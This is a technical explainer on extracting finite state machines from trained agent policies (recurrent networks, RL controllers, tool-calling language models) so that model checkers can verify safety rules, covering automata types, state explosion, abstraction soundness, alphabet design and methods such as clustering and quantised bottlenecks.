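# Extracting Checkable State Machines from Trained Agent Policies

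## Policies, state machines and model checking

One way to check the behaviour of a trained policy is to extract a smaller state machine from it and check that instead. A policy is a neural network that maps what an agent has observed so far to its next action; the agent may be a robot, a game player or a program that calls software tools. Engineers usually train policies by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward, and nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Model checking, a method available since the 1980s, can prove that a system never breaks a given rule, but it needs a system with a manageable number of states. Extraction produces a finite state machine that imitates the policy, and a model checker then searches that machine. The resulting proof applies to the machine, and most of the difficulty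 of the subject lies in working out how much of it also applies to the policy, which depends on how the two differ.

### What a policy is

The simplest policies have no memory. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes a feed-forward network that steers a robot. Its inputs are lidar readings (distances measured by laser) and features of the goal, and its outputs are scores for forward, left and right. The robot takes the action with the highest score, so the same inputs always lead to the same action, whatever happened before. Existing software can check one decision of such a network, such as whether any reading within the sensor's error would make "forward" the top score when an obstacle is straight ahead. The problem is NP-hard, and exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network. The check also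 covers only a single step. As Marzari and colleagues point out, a policy can pass it at every step and still violate safety over a long run as errors compound.

Many tasks need memory. For example, a car at a traffic light needs to know only the present colour, but at a junction with stop signs its controller has to keep count of the cars that arrived earlier (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023, *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*). A recurrent network holds such information in its hidden state, a vector of *d* numbers that it updates at every step. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) writes a recurrent policy as two functions, one that computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current observation, and one that turns the hidden state into a probability for each action. One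 of the paper's test problems is a maze with about 4,800 states and only 22 distinct observations, so many positions look alike and only the history distinguishes them.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, works from a window of the most recent symbols, called tokens. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats each possible content of the window as one state. With two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window that holds up to three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. If the window holds 101 and the model emits 1, the oldest token drops out and the next state is 011. With *T* tokens and a window of *K*, the number of states grows as *Tᴷ*. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, a model from 2020, has about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions. A language model that chooses tool calls from a task description and a history of observations is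 a policy with this kind of state space.

A policy with memory is thus already a state machine. Its states are the possible contents of the memory, each observation moves it from one state to another, and the state and observation together fix the action or the odds of each action. The number of states makes extraction difficult. In theory, a hidden state can take infinitely many values. On a computer that stores each number in 32 bits, a hidden state of 64 numbers can take 2²⁰⁴⁸ values, about 10⁶¹⁶. Extraction has a chance only because most differences between these values may never affect what the agent does. The results of Hudák and colleagues suggest this. On seven planning problems, machines with 3 to 20 memory states scored close to the recurrent networks they imitated.

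### Five kinds of machine

Consider a program that hands out records on request, but only after it has received a valid password.

A **deterministic finite automaton** has finitely many states, a start state, and a table that gives exactly one next state for each state and input symbol. It accepts a sequence if the sequence ends in a state marked as accepting. Such automata can express rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that authentication must precede data access. Three states are enough for this rule: *no login yet*, *logged in* and *violation*. A login moves the automaton from *no login yet* to *logged in*, where it stays. A data access in *no login yet* moves it to *violation*, where it also stays. Every state except *violation* is accepting.

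A **Mealy machine** emits an output on each transition. The record program needs two states, *locked* and *unlocked*. In *locked*, a request produces "refuse" and changes nothing, while a password produces "greet" and moves the machine to *unlocked*. In *unlocked*, a request produces "data" and a password produces "greet" again.

A **Moore machine** attaches the output to the state, so different outputs require different states. The same program needs three states: *refusing* (where it starts), *greeting* and *delivering*. A password always leads to *greeting*. A request in *refusing* leads back to *refusing*, and a request in *greeting* or *delivering* leads to *delivering*. Hudák and colleagues use Mealy-like machines because these machines need fewer memory states.

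A **finite-state controller** is a policy that has finitely many memory states and may make random choices. It consists of a set of memory states *N*, a start state, an action function δ and an update function η. The action function gives the probability of each action *a* for a memory state *n* and an observation *z*, and the update function gives the probability of each next memory state. Suppose a robot patrols a corridor of three cells and its sensor reports only "middle" or "end". Two memory states, *east* and *west*, store its direction. In *east*, on "middle", the robot moves east with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1; on "end", it moves west and its memory changes to *west*. The rules for *west* are the same with the directions swapped.

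A **Markov chain** has no inputs. Each transition has a probability that depends only on the current state. For example, a delivery task might have the states *working*, *done* and *crashed*. At every step in *working*, the task continues with probability 0.9, succeeds with probability 0.095 and crashes with probability 0.005. *Done* and *crashed* are final.

### Model checking

*Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) traces the method to papers published in the early 1980s by Clarke and Emerson in the United States and by Sifakis in France. A model checker takes a state machine (the model) and a rule, and searches the states exhaustively to check whether the rule holds. If it fails, most model checkers return a violating run, which is a path through the machine that breaks the rule.

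Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". The most common are "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". "Never X before Y" becomes "either X stays false until Y happens, or X never happens". Wongpiromsarn and colleagues used a rule of this form on Alice, a driverless car that the California Institute of Technology built for a race. The rule was that the car enters its disabled mode only after a disable command. They checked it together with six other properties of the module that handled stop commands, and an early version of the module failed. The violating run showed that the module's state did not always change when a command arrived. If a pause command came in the middle of a processing cycle and a run command followed at once, the car would not stop. The team rewrote the software to queue commands and process them one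 by one.

For the record program, the model checker runs the two-state Mealy machine and the three-state rule automaton side by side and records which pairs of states can occur together. A valid password counts as a login, and the output "data" counts as a data access. The search starts at (*locked*, *no login yet*). A request leaves that pair unchanged, and a password leads to (*unlocked*, *logged in*), which no input can leave. Only these two of the six pairs can occur, and neither contains *violation*, so the rule holds for input sequences of every length. If the machine had a fault where a refused request moved it to a third state, *pestered*, and a request in *pestered* produced "data", the search would reach *violation* after two steps and return the run "request, request". For rules that require something to happen eventually, the model checker looks for a loop on which it never happens.

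Unlike testing, model checking is exhaustive. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses the term falsification for methods that only search for violations. These methods are good at finding bugs, but a search that finds no violations does not guarantee that there are none.

When the model contains chance, the rule can put a bound on a probability, such as "the probability of ever reaching a crash is below 1%". In the delivery example, let *p* be the probability of crashing at some point from *working*. A crash happens either at this step (probability 0.005) or later, if the task continues (probability 0.9), so *p* = 0.005 + 0.9*p*, which gives *p* = 0.05. The risk of 0.5% per step adds up to 5%, so the rule fails. A probabilistic model checker solves a system of such equations, one for each state. The rule can also have a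 deadline. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the example of an agent that must not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps. Within 30 steps, the delivery task still has a crash probability of about 4.8%. No single run proves that a probability bound fails, because the probability is summed over many possible runs.

### Why the number of states matters

A policy is only half of a system. Whether a robot collides depends on its actions and on what the world does in response, so the model checker has to follow both, and the number of combined states is the product of the two counts. The corridor robot has three cells and two memory states, which makes six pairs (the robot can reach four of them). In the notation of Hudák and colleagues, if *s* is the state of the environment, *n* the memory state and *z* the observation in *s*, the combined system is a Markov chain with

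T(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a).

The probability of moving to *s′* with a given memory update is the probability of that update times the probability that the environment moves to *s′*, summed over the actions that the controller might take. For the robot in the middle cell with memory *east*, the probability of reaching the east end with its memory unchanged is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9.

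The product of *n* components with *m* states each can have *mⁿ* states, as Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis explain, and a single *n*-bit counter has 2ⁿ. This "state explosion" has driven much of the research in model checking. In 2009 they estimated that model checkers that list states one at a time could handle about a million. Symbolic methods, which store large sets of states as compact formulas, had handled 10²⁰ states and later more than 10¹²⁰, but they exploit the regular structure of circuits and protocols, and a trained network has no obvious equivalent.

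These limits make small machines appealing. The largest single environment that Hudák and colleagues tested, a drone problem, has about 520,000 states. With an extracted controller of three memory states, the product has at most 1.56 million states, and their model checker could compute the controller's success probability directly. With a hidden state of 64 32-bit numbers, the product could have about 10⁶²² states. The team had to estimate the performance of the recurrent networks themselves from 512 simulated runs. Even among small controllers, the larger ones produced by one of the team's two extraction methods took up to six times as long to verify. The rule being checked can enlarge the product further, since the automaton for a temporal formula can be exponentially larger than the formula.

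All of this assumes a finite model of the environment. Manganaris and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete model can faithfully represent a robot's surroundings, and they report that research has moved towards methods that scale better. An incorrect environment model can invalidate the result of model checking even when the extracted machine copies the policy perfectly.

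### When a verdict carries over to the policy

If no run of the machine breaks a rule, no run of the policy breaks it either, provided that every policy state *s* has a counterpart α(*s*) in the machine and three conditions hold. The counterpart of the policy's start state must be the machine's start state. Whenever the policy can move from *s* to *t*, the machine must be able to move from α(*s*) to α(*t*). And *s* and α(*s*) must agree on every fact that the rule mentions. Every run of the policy then has a matching run in the machine, so the rule carries over to the policy. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis state this result as a theorem for every rule about all runs, which includes safety rules such as "never X before Y". The theorem does not cover probability bounds. It also does not cover claims that some run exists, for example that the agent can reach its goal, because the machine may have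 runs that the policy lacks.

A machine that meets the conditions is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the policy can do and possibly more. The extra behaviour causes false alarms. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. They merge green and yellow into a single state, *go*. Since green leads to yellow, *go* now leads to itself, and the merged machine can stay in *go* for ever. It therefore violates the rule "the light always turns red again", although the real light obeys it. To remove such false alarms, they check the machine and replay any violating run on the original system. If the original cannot produce that run, they split the merged state that made it possible and check again. On a Fujitsu chip design that two existing model checkers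 could not verify, this method found a subtle error after three refinements.

The guarantee depends on how the machine was built. Clarke and Grumberg's team had the program's code, so their tool could derive every transition, and it kept a transition from one merged state to another whenever any member of the first had a transition to a member of the second. Algorithms that learn a machine from a policy, such as L\* and Alergia, work from a finite number of runs, so the machine may lack a transition that no run showed. For example, a neural version of the record program might refuse 49 requests in a row and grant the fiftieth. If every run used for learning is shorter than that, the two-state Mealy machine fits all of them. The model checker then correctly proves that this machine never releases data before a login, even though the policy does so at the fiftieth request.

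A learned machine can also allow actions that the policy never takes. This error is easier to detect, because replaying the violating run on the policy exposes it. There is no such simple test for behaviour missing from the machine. Ruling that out would require showing, for every input sequence, that the policy does only what the machine allows. For recurrent networks in general, no algorithm can decide even whether the network and the machine behave alike.

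Work on extraction therefore surrounds the model checker with steps that look for differences between machine and policy:

1. **Fix the alphabet.** Choose the finite set of input and output symbols, and the mapper that turns raw observations and actions into them.
2. **Extract.** Build a machine from the policy's hidden states or from its runs.
3. **Test for disagreement.** Search for input sequences on which machine and policy differ, and correct the machine with each one found.
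4. **Measure the error.** Estimate how often the two still differ, and on which inputs.
5. **Check.** Combine the machine with a model of the environment and run the model checker on the rule.
6. **Replay.** Run the policy itself on any violating run, to see whether the violation is real.

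## Deciding what the machine should describe

Suppose a household robot cooks and cleans, and its owner wants a guarantee that it never leaves the stove on for more than ten minutes while it is out of the kitchen. Before extracting a state machine, an engineer has to decide which system it should describe and which symbols it should use. Both decisions limit what a model checker can find later.

### Three scopes

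A machine can describe the policy alone, the environment alone, or the two in a closed loop, where each action affects what the agent observes next.

| Scope | What it needs | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | Query access to the policy, or logs of its observations and actions | Is there any sequence of observations after which the robot walks out with the stove on? |
| Environment alone | A hand-written model, or logs from which to learn one | Can any choice of actions keep the stove safe? |
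| Closed loop | The policy and an environment model, or logs of the two together | How likely is this robot to leave the stove on for too long? |

A machine that describes only the policy is the easiest to obtain, because the engineer only has to run the network on chosen inputs. It covers every sequence of observations, including sequences that no real flat could produce, such as a stove that switches itself on and off at every step. Some runs that violate a rule will therefore be impossible in practice. The single-decision checks that Marzari and colleagues survey have the same limitation, since they also evaluate the policy without its environment. However, a rule that holds for every sequence of observations also holds in any flat.

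A model of the environment alone gives only bounds on what a particular policy will do. Gross and Spieker (2024) show how loose these bounds can be in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. In Freeway, a game where a chicken crosses a busy road, the environment model allows a success probability of 1.0, but their trained policy reaches the other side with probability 0.7. In a second game, where the agent must avoid two moving obstacles, the environment model allows a collision probability of up to 1.0 within 100 steps, but the trained policy collides with probability 0.84.

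Gross and Spieker got the figures for the trained policies by building the closed loop. Their program starts in the environment's first state, queries the policy for its action probabilities, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state. It combines the policy's probabilities with the environment's in the same way as for the corridor robot. The size of the network does not matter, because the program only queries it. However, the method requires discrete states and a policy without memory. If a policy has memory, an extracted machine can supply a finite set of memory states to combine with the environment.

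### When no environment model exists

Engineers can also learn the environment model from logs. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) did this in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* to build shields, which block an agent's risky actions. Engineers can compute a shield from an abstract model that captures only the aspects of the environment relevant to safety, as *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes.

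Tappler and colleagues tested their method on 24 grid maps with slippery tiles and pits, where the rule was never to enter a pit. They described each position only by its terrain type and the directions of any adjacent pits. After every 1,000 training episodes, a learning algorithm used the logs to build a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain whose probabilities also depend on the agent's action. They used this model to compute each action's best achievable probability of avoiding pits over the next two steps. A shield then blocked any action whose probability was less than 95% of the safest action's. On the largest map with walls, shielded agents consistently reached the goal after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents still failed to do so after 30,000. The shield made hardly any difference on maps where the pits were further from the best routes.

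Logs never cover every action in every state, so the team had to decide what the model should assume about untried actions. During training they treated an untried action as harmless, because otherwise the shield would have prevented exploration. For the final shield they recommend treating it as a violation. Anyone who model-checks a learned environment faces the same choice. Assuming that untried actions are harmless can hide a danger, while assuming that they are violations causes false alarms. The method also cannot guarantee absolute safety, since the agent has to fall into some pits before the logs contain any evidence about them. Similarly, unless the engineer has a simulator, the household robot would have to experience kitchen fires before it could learn about them.

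### Mappers

The mapper translates between raw data, such as camera images and motor commands, and the symbols of the alphabet. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, distinguishes abstraction, which turns raw outputs into symbols, from concretisation, which turns a symbol chosen by the learning algorithm into a raw input that the system can process. Concretisation can be difficult for a policy that works from images, because countless images could represent a symbol such as "stove on, robot in the hallway", and the mapper has to produce one. An engineer who learns only from logs does not need concretisation.

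Much of the theory comes from research on network protocols, whose messages contain arbitrary numbers and text. In *Automata Learning Through Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Aarts, Heidarian and colleagues describe a login procedure in which a user registers a name and password and later logs in with them. The possible inputs are infinite, but the mapper reduces them to the four symbols *register*, *correct login*, *wrong login* and *logout*. It has to store the registered name and password, because whether a login is correct depends on an earlier input. The stove rule also needs a mapper with memory, since no single image shows how long the robot has been away.

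Aarts and colleagues also prove that if the learned machine allows every symbol sequence the real system can produce through the mapper, then translating the machine back into raw inputs and outputs gives an over-approximation of the system. In that case, a safety rule written in the symbols that holds for the learned machine also holds for the real system. However, their learning tool can only use test sequences to approximate the check that the machine allows every such sequence.

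Engineers can write a mapper's predicates by hand, as in the login and pit examples. Aarts, Jonsson and Uijen had earlier used hand-written mappers to learn a model of SIP, a protocol for setting up internet calls. The model had 29 states and 3,741 transitions, and they had to revise the mappers repeatedly while learning it. For agents that read and write text, a language model can propose the categories instead.

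A fixed grid requires less knowledge of the task. It divides each dimension of the observation into intervals and treats each combination of intervals as a symbol, but the number of symbols grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten intervals per dimension, a task with two dimensions (such as a car's position and speed) has 100 symbols. Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which a spacecraft has to land, has eight dimensions and would need 100 million symbols.

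An algorithm can also learn the cells from data. In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023) recorded 2,500 runs of trained agents on each of four control tasks. They grouped the observations into 128 to 512 clusters and added labels for the start, the goal and failure. The environment models had 213 to 1,122 states. Without clustering, they would have had 210,000 to 560,000 states, because no observation occurred twice. More clusters gave better models but took longer to process.

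On the two tasks with the most dimensions, the team first reduced each observation to fewer features, and here human knowledge still helped a great deal. They computed a new policy from each learned model and ran it on the real task. In Lunar Lander, the policy landed successfully in 81% of runs when the team had chosen the features by hand and in 35% when an algorithm had chosen them. They also suggest a simple check on the features: train a small decision tree to predict the agent's action from them. If it predicts about as well as a tree that receives the full observation, the features probably contain what the agent needs for the task. (A further option, quantised bottlenecks, trains a network to discretise its own observations and memory.)

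Clustering by similarity can fail in safety work because two observations can be numerically close but differ in the one respect that matters, such as whether a stove knob is at "off" or at its lowest setting.

### Deriving the predicates from the rule

The rule is therefore the best place to start. The stove rule involves three facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each fact is either true or false, so there are at most eight input symbols. The output symbols must include the actions that change these facts, such as switching the stove on or off and entering or leaving the kitchen.

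If one of the three facts is missing, the engineer will notice, because nobody can write the rule without it. It is more dangerous when the rule itself leaves out a relevant fact. Suppose the stove runs on gas and the flame can go out while the knob is still open. If the alphabet records only the knob's position, a room filling with gas produces the same symbols as a pot simmering normally, so the model checker cannot find the danger.

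The facts in the rule may also be too few to predict the policy. Suppose the robot is in the hallway, the stove is on and four minutes have passed. The policy sends the robot back to the kitchen if its battery is at 80%, but to the charger in the bedroom if it is at 15%. Both observations map to the symbol *on, away, under ten minutes*, so the symbol doesn't determine the action. A machine extracted only from runs with a full battery will always send the robot back to the kitchen, and it will pass the check.

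### Signs of a bad alphabet

A deterministic policy that starts from the same memory and receives the same raw observations always takes the same actions. If the same sequence of symbols produces different actions in repeated runs, the alphabet has merged observations that the policy treats differently. This test works only if the runs use different raw observations for the same symbol. If an engineer always represents *on, away, under ten minutes* by the same image with a full battery, the test can't detect whether battery level changes the policy's actions.

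A second symptom is a machine that keeps growing as more data comes in. Muškardin describes this happening when the alphabet is too large. An algorithm that queries the system keeps finding new distinguishing inputs, and one that works from logs merges no states, so its machine merely lists the recorded runs. An alphabet that is too coarse can have the same effect. On the smallest maps with walls, the models that Tappler and colleagues learned for their shields had more states than the maps had tiles. Tiles with the same terrain and the same adjacent pits shared a symbol, and the algorithm added states to tell them apart by their history. The repeatability test helps to distinguish the two cases, since only an alphabet that is too coarse should fail it. A policy that uses a lot of memory will also produce a large machine, whatever the alphabet.

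### Splitting a symbol that is too coarse

*Automata Learning with Automated Alphabet Abstraction Refinement* (Howar, Steffen and Merten, 2011) shows how to repair a coarse alphabet automatically. Its example is a program that receives numbered messages and accepts even and odd numbers alternately. The program's counter can grow without limit, so it has infinitely many states. The learning algorithm starts with only two input symbols, *msg* for any message and *recv* for a request to deliver it. It uses message 0 to represent all messages and learns a machine with three states.

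A test then finds a distinguishing input: message 72, *recv*, message 73. The program accepts both messages. If message 0 replaces both, the symbols stay the same, but the program ignores the second message. To locate the cause, the algorithm replaces one input at a time from left to right. Replacing 72 with 0 changes nothing, but replacing 73 changes the output, so 73 and 0 cannot share a symbol, and the algorithm splits *msg* into *msg0* and *msg1*. To classify any other message, it puts the message in the same position and observes the output. The final machine has four states and describes the program correctly.

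Each distinguishing input adds either a state or a symbol, so the process ends if a finite machine and a finite alphabet suffice. Howar and colleagues prove that it ends with the coarsest refinement of the original alphabet that makes the system deterministic. The proof assumes a perfect answer to every equivalence query, which is not available for a neural network. LearnLib, a widely used library for learning state machines, now includes the method. *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025) notes that the method works only if a finite partition of the inputs exists. A policy that switches behaviour at a battery level of 20% may have such a partition, but a recurrent network may not if tiny differences between observations build up over a long run.

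Howar's method assigns each input to a symbol regardless of what came before. Aarts and colleagues' tool, Tomte, extends refinement to mappers with memory, but only for systems that compare values for equality and do not calculate with them. *Learning Abstracted Non-deterministic Finite State Machines* instead leaves the alphabet coarse, accepts a machine with several possible outputs for the same input, and merges similar states to keep the machine small. In the battery example, such a machine would allow both the kitchen and the charger, and a model checker would consider both.

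With access to the network's weights, engineers can refine predicates without relying on sampled runs. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann compute an over-approximation of the states that the policy can reach, and refine the predicates when this over-approximation is too coarse. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, the policy is safe in the modelled environment. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that an earlier version of the method needs a formal model of the task as well as the weights, and that the user has to supply the predicates.

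### Policies that choose at random

Many policies compute a probability for each action and then sample an action according to those probabilities. Such a policy can fail the repeatability test even with a perfect alphabet. The common remedy is to make the policy greedy, so that it always takes the most likely action. This makes queries repeatable, but it also replaces the original policy with a different one.

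The two modes can give very different results. In Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a wall and dodging falling objects, Gross and Spieker checked the same trained network in both modes. The greedy version reached 8,192 states and had a collision probability of 0.0, while the sampling version reached 40,960 states and had a collision probability of 1.0. The property had no deadline, so even a small risk at each step could add up to certainty. In Freeway and the obstacle game, the two versions gave the same probabilities. An engineer therefore cannot assume that the greedy version is a good substitute, and should check the version that will run.

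To keep the randomness, the engineer can record the action probabilities instead of the drawn action. The repeatability test then compares probabilities, which a network without internal randomness reproduces exactly for the same raw inputs. If only the drawn actions are visible, the engineer has to run each symbol sequence many times and compare the results statistically. Observations that share a symbol will rarely have identical action probabilities. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) handles this by computing a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each action for each region of observations, and it refines the abstraction by splitting regions. If the household robot returns to the stove with probability 0.9 on a full battery and 0.6 on a low one, a symbol that covers only these two cases gets the interval from 0.6 to 0.9,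 and the model checker can calculate with the worst value in that interval.

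## Reading a machine out of a recurrent network's memory

Once the engineer has an alphabet, the oldest methods extract the machine from the network's hidden state. If the hidden vectors fall into a few groups, and all vectors in a group lead to the same behaviour, each group can serve as one state of the machine. Jacobsson's survey *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2005) dates this research to the early 1990s. Most of the work aimed to explain networks or to find the rule behind a set of examples. A safety check has different requirements, and some results that succeed as explanations do not meet them.

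### Cutting the hidden state into a grid

The early experiments used networks that read a string of 0s and 1s and then accept or reject it. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided the range of each neuron, from 0 to 1, into *q* equal intervals. With *N* neurons this gives *qᴺ* cells, each a possible state. The search starts in the cell that contains the network's initial hidden state. From each cell it reaches, it feeds the network each input symbol in turn and draws an arrow to the cell where the new hidden state lands, adding that cell as a state if it is new. The search proceeds breadth-first, one symbol further from the start each time, until it finds no new cells. A standard algorithm then minimises the machine by merging states that give the same accept or reject result for every further input.

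Suppose a network with two neurons has learned the record program, and *q* = 2, so each neuron is either low (below 0.5) or high. The hidden state starts at (0.1, 0.2), in the cell low-low. A request moves it to (0.2, 0.3), which is in the same cell, so the search draws a loop. A password moves it to (0.9, 0.3), in the new cell high-low. From there, a request leads back to high-low, but a second password leads to (0.9, 0.7), in high-high. From high-high, a request leads to high-low and a password leads back to high-high. The search has found three states, but high-low and high-high give the same outputs for any inputs that follow, so minimisation merges them, leaving two states, *locked* and *unlocked*.

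Giles and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated ten-state automaton that they did not look at beforehand. They trained networks with six and ten neurons on 1,000 strings and extracted machines with several values of *q*. One ten-state machine kept reappearing, while the others were all different and usually had more than 100 states. They correctly guessed that the recurring machine was the right one. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) likewise recommends choosing the smallest machine that agrees with the training strings.

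On strings of up to 15 symbols, the networks usually made errors on less than 1% of the strings, while the extracted machine made none. This helps someone who wants to learn the grammar, but it is a serious abstraction error for a safety check, because the machine leaves out the network's mistakes that the check is meant to find.

The grid also grows very quickly. With *q* = 2 and 50 neurons there are 2⁵⁰ cells, about 10¹⁵. If two intervals turn out to be too coarse, moving to three multiplies the number of cells by 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million. The search only has to visit the cells that the network reaches, and for small grammars these are few, but nothing guarantees this for a larger task. A grid also refines every dimension everywhere, even if only one region needs it. (Weiss and colleagues later split regions only where a test had exposed a disagreement.)

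Another weakness is that the search represents each cell by the first vector that lands in it. The network that refuses 49 requests and grants the fiftieth might do so by raising its first neuron's value slightly at each refusal, until it passes 0.5 at the fiftieth request. After one request the vector is still in the same cell, so the search draws a loop and never tries a second, and the resulting machine refuses every request. Kolen objected more generally in 1994 that tiny differences between a recurrent network's hidden states can grow exponentially, so two vectors in one cell may move to different cells on the same input. The machine's transitions then seem random, although the network is deterministic.

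### Clustering and the Tomita grammars

Clustering removes the dependence on the number of neurons. The engineer runs the network on many strings, records every hidden state, and uses an algorithm such as k-means to sort them into *K* groups of nearby vectors. The engineer has to choose *K* in advance. If *K* is smaller than the number of states the task requires, the extracted machine cannot be correct. If *K* is too large, the surplus clusters mostly become redundant states, which minimisation removes.

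*An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) studies how reliably this extraction works on the Tomita grammars. These are seven sets of binary strings that Tomita published in 1982, and researchers have used them as a standard test since.

| Grammar | Strings it accepts | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | "10" repeated any number of times | 3 |
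| 3 | No odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | No "000" anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | The number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | A run of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of which may be empty | 5 |

For each grammar, they trained ten networks from random initial hidden states and extracted a machine from each network with every *K* from 3 to 15, giving 130 extractions. All 130 were correct for grammar 1, but only half were for grammar 3, and the average over the seven grammars was 75%. A small *K* explains many of the failures. Since the training strings had at least three symbols, the machines for grammar 3 needed a sixth state to track length, so extraction could not succeed at the lowest values of *K*. With a large enough *K*, the initial hidden state made little difference, which is some evidence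 against Kolen's worry, though only for very small tasks.

The amount of training also mattered. The network needed about 800 passes through the training data to learn grammar 5, in which changing any single symbol of an accepted string produces a rejected one. Before then, it misclassified many strings, and every machine extracted from it was also wrong.

The opposite happened with grammar 4. After 40 passes, the network classified all the short test strings correctly but only about 1% of a sample of 200-symbol strings. The machine extracted from it classified all the long strings correctly. A model checker would have found no fault in the machine, although the network was wrong on almost every long input. Such errors are more likely because Wang and colleagues counted where each cluster led on each symbol and kept only the most frequent destination, which removes rare behaviour along with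 noise. The over-approximation of Clarke and Grumberg's team would keep these rare transitions.

Some networks have no exact machine. Blair and Pollack (1995) point out in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite automaton recognises. One such language is any number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, which requires a counter with no upper limit. Adding states to the machine can make it correct for longer strings, but no finite number of states makes it correct for all of them.

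### Quantised bottlenecks

Grids and clusters produce a machine that stands beside the network. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, instead made the network itself discrete. Their method, quantised bottleneck insertion, also handles observations such as images, for which the engineer has no ready-made alphabet. It has six steps:

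1. Run the trained policy and record its hidden states, together with the features that it computes from each observation.
2. Train two autoencoders, one on the hidden states and one on the features. An autoencoder has an encoder *E*, which turns a vector *x* into a code, and a decoder *D*, which reconstructs the vector. Here each entry of the code must be −1, 0 or 1, so the output is *D*(round(*E*(*x*))).
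3. Insert the autoencoders into the network at the points where it passes on its memory and its features. It now remembers and perceives only what the codes preserve.
4. If performance drops, fine-tune the combined network on the original policy's runs until its action probabilities match. Koul and colleagues found this much more stable than training it to copy only the chosen actions.
5. Run the combined network and tabulate each transition. Every memory code that occurs becomes a state, and every observation code becomes an input symbol.
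6. Minimise the machine, and merge input symbols that have the same effect in every state.

Rounding makes step 2 difficult because training relies on slopes, and the slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. Koul and colleagues used a "straight-through" estimate, which treats the rounding step during training as if it passed its input through unchanged. They also replaced the usual activation function, tanh, with φ(*x*) = 1.5 tanh(*x*) + 0.5 tanh(−3*x*). Its slope at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so a range of inputs around zero produces values close to 0. With tanh, which is steep there, the encoder would rarely produce the code 0.

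They first tried the method on tasks where they knew the right machine. In a family of small memory tasks, they recovered it in 11 of 12 experiments. In the twelfth, the network with both autoencoders inserted was right 98% of the time, and the machine had 50 states instead of 10. Each autoencoder worked perfectly when inserted alone, so the two errors had added up. On Tomita grammar 5, codes of eight entries also gave too large a machine, with 115 states, and accuracy was 96%. Codes of 16 entries gave the correct machine, which has four states. An unexpectedly large machine can therefore be a sign of small errors in the discretisation.

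The team then extracted machines from policies that play six Atari games and see only the screen. The table gives the results for memory codes with 64 entries and observation codes with 400.

| Game | Score of original policy | Score of machine | States before minimisation | States after | Observation symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
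| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 | 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 2,621 | 14 | 119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 415 | 1,888 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,235 | 1,625 | 12 | 29 |

A code with 64 three-valued entries can take 3⁶⁴ values, about 3 × 10³⁰, but the Pong policy used only 373 of them. Minimisation reduced these to three states, one for each action, and the resulting machine achieved a perfect score. In this machine, each of the ten observation symbols leads to the same next state whatever the current state, so the policy appeared to need no memory. The machines for Freeway and Bowling have a single observation symbol, so they ignore the screen. The Freeway policy moves up at every step.

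The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The original policy does this, but the discretised network doesn't, and the game times out. Koul and colleagues had added variety to the autoencoders' training data by letting the policy act at random 30% of the time from some point in each run, but this was not enough. Dangerous situations are often rare too, so a safety check could miss them for the same reason.

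### What the small machines left out

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* treats the method as a way to explain policies, but Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that even a machine with very few states can be hard to explain. In one setting, minimisation reduced the machine for Pong from 383 states to 3. The screens that led to a given state of a minimal machine showed situations that a person would consider quite different. In Ms. Pac-Man, one state included screens from the beginning and the end of a game, with and without a ghost nearby.

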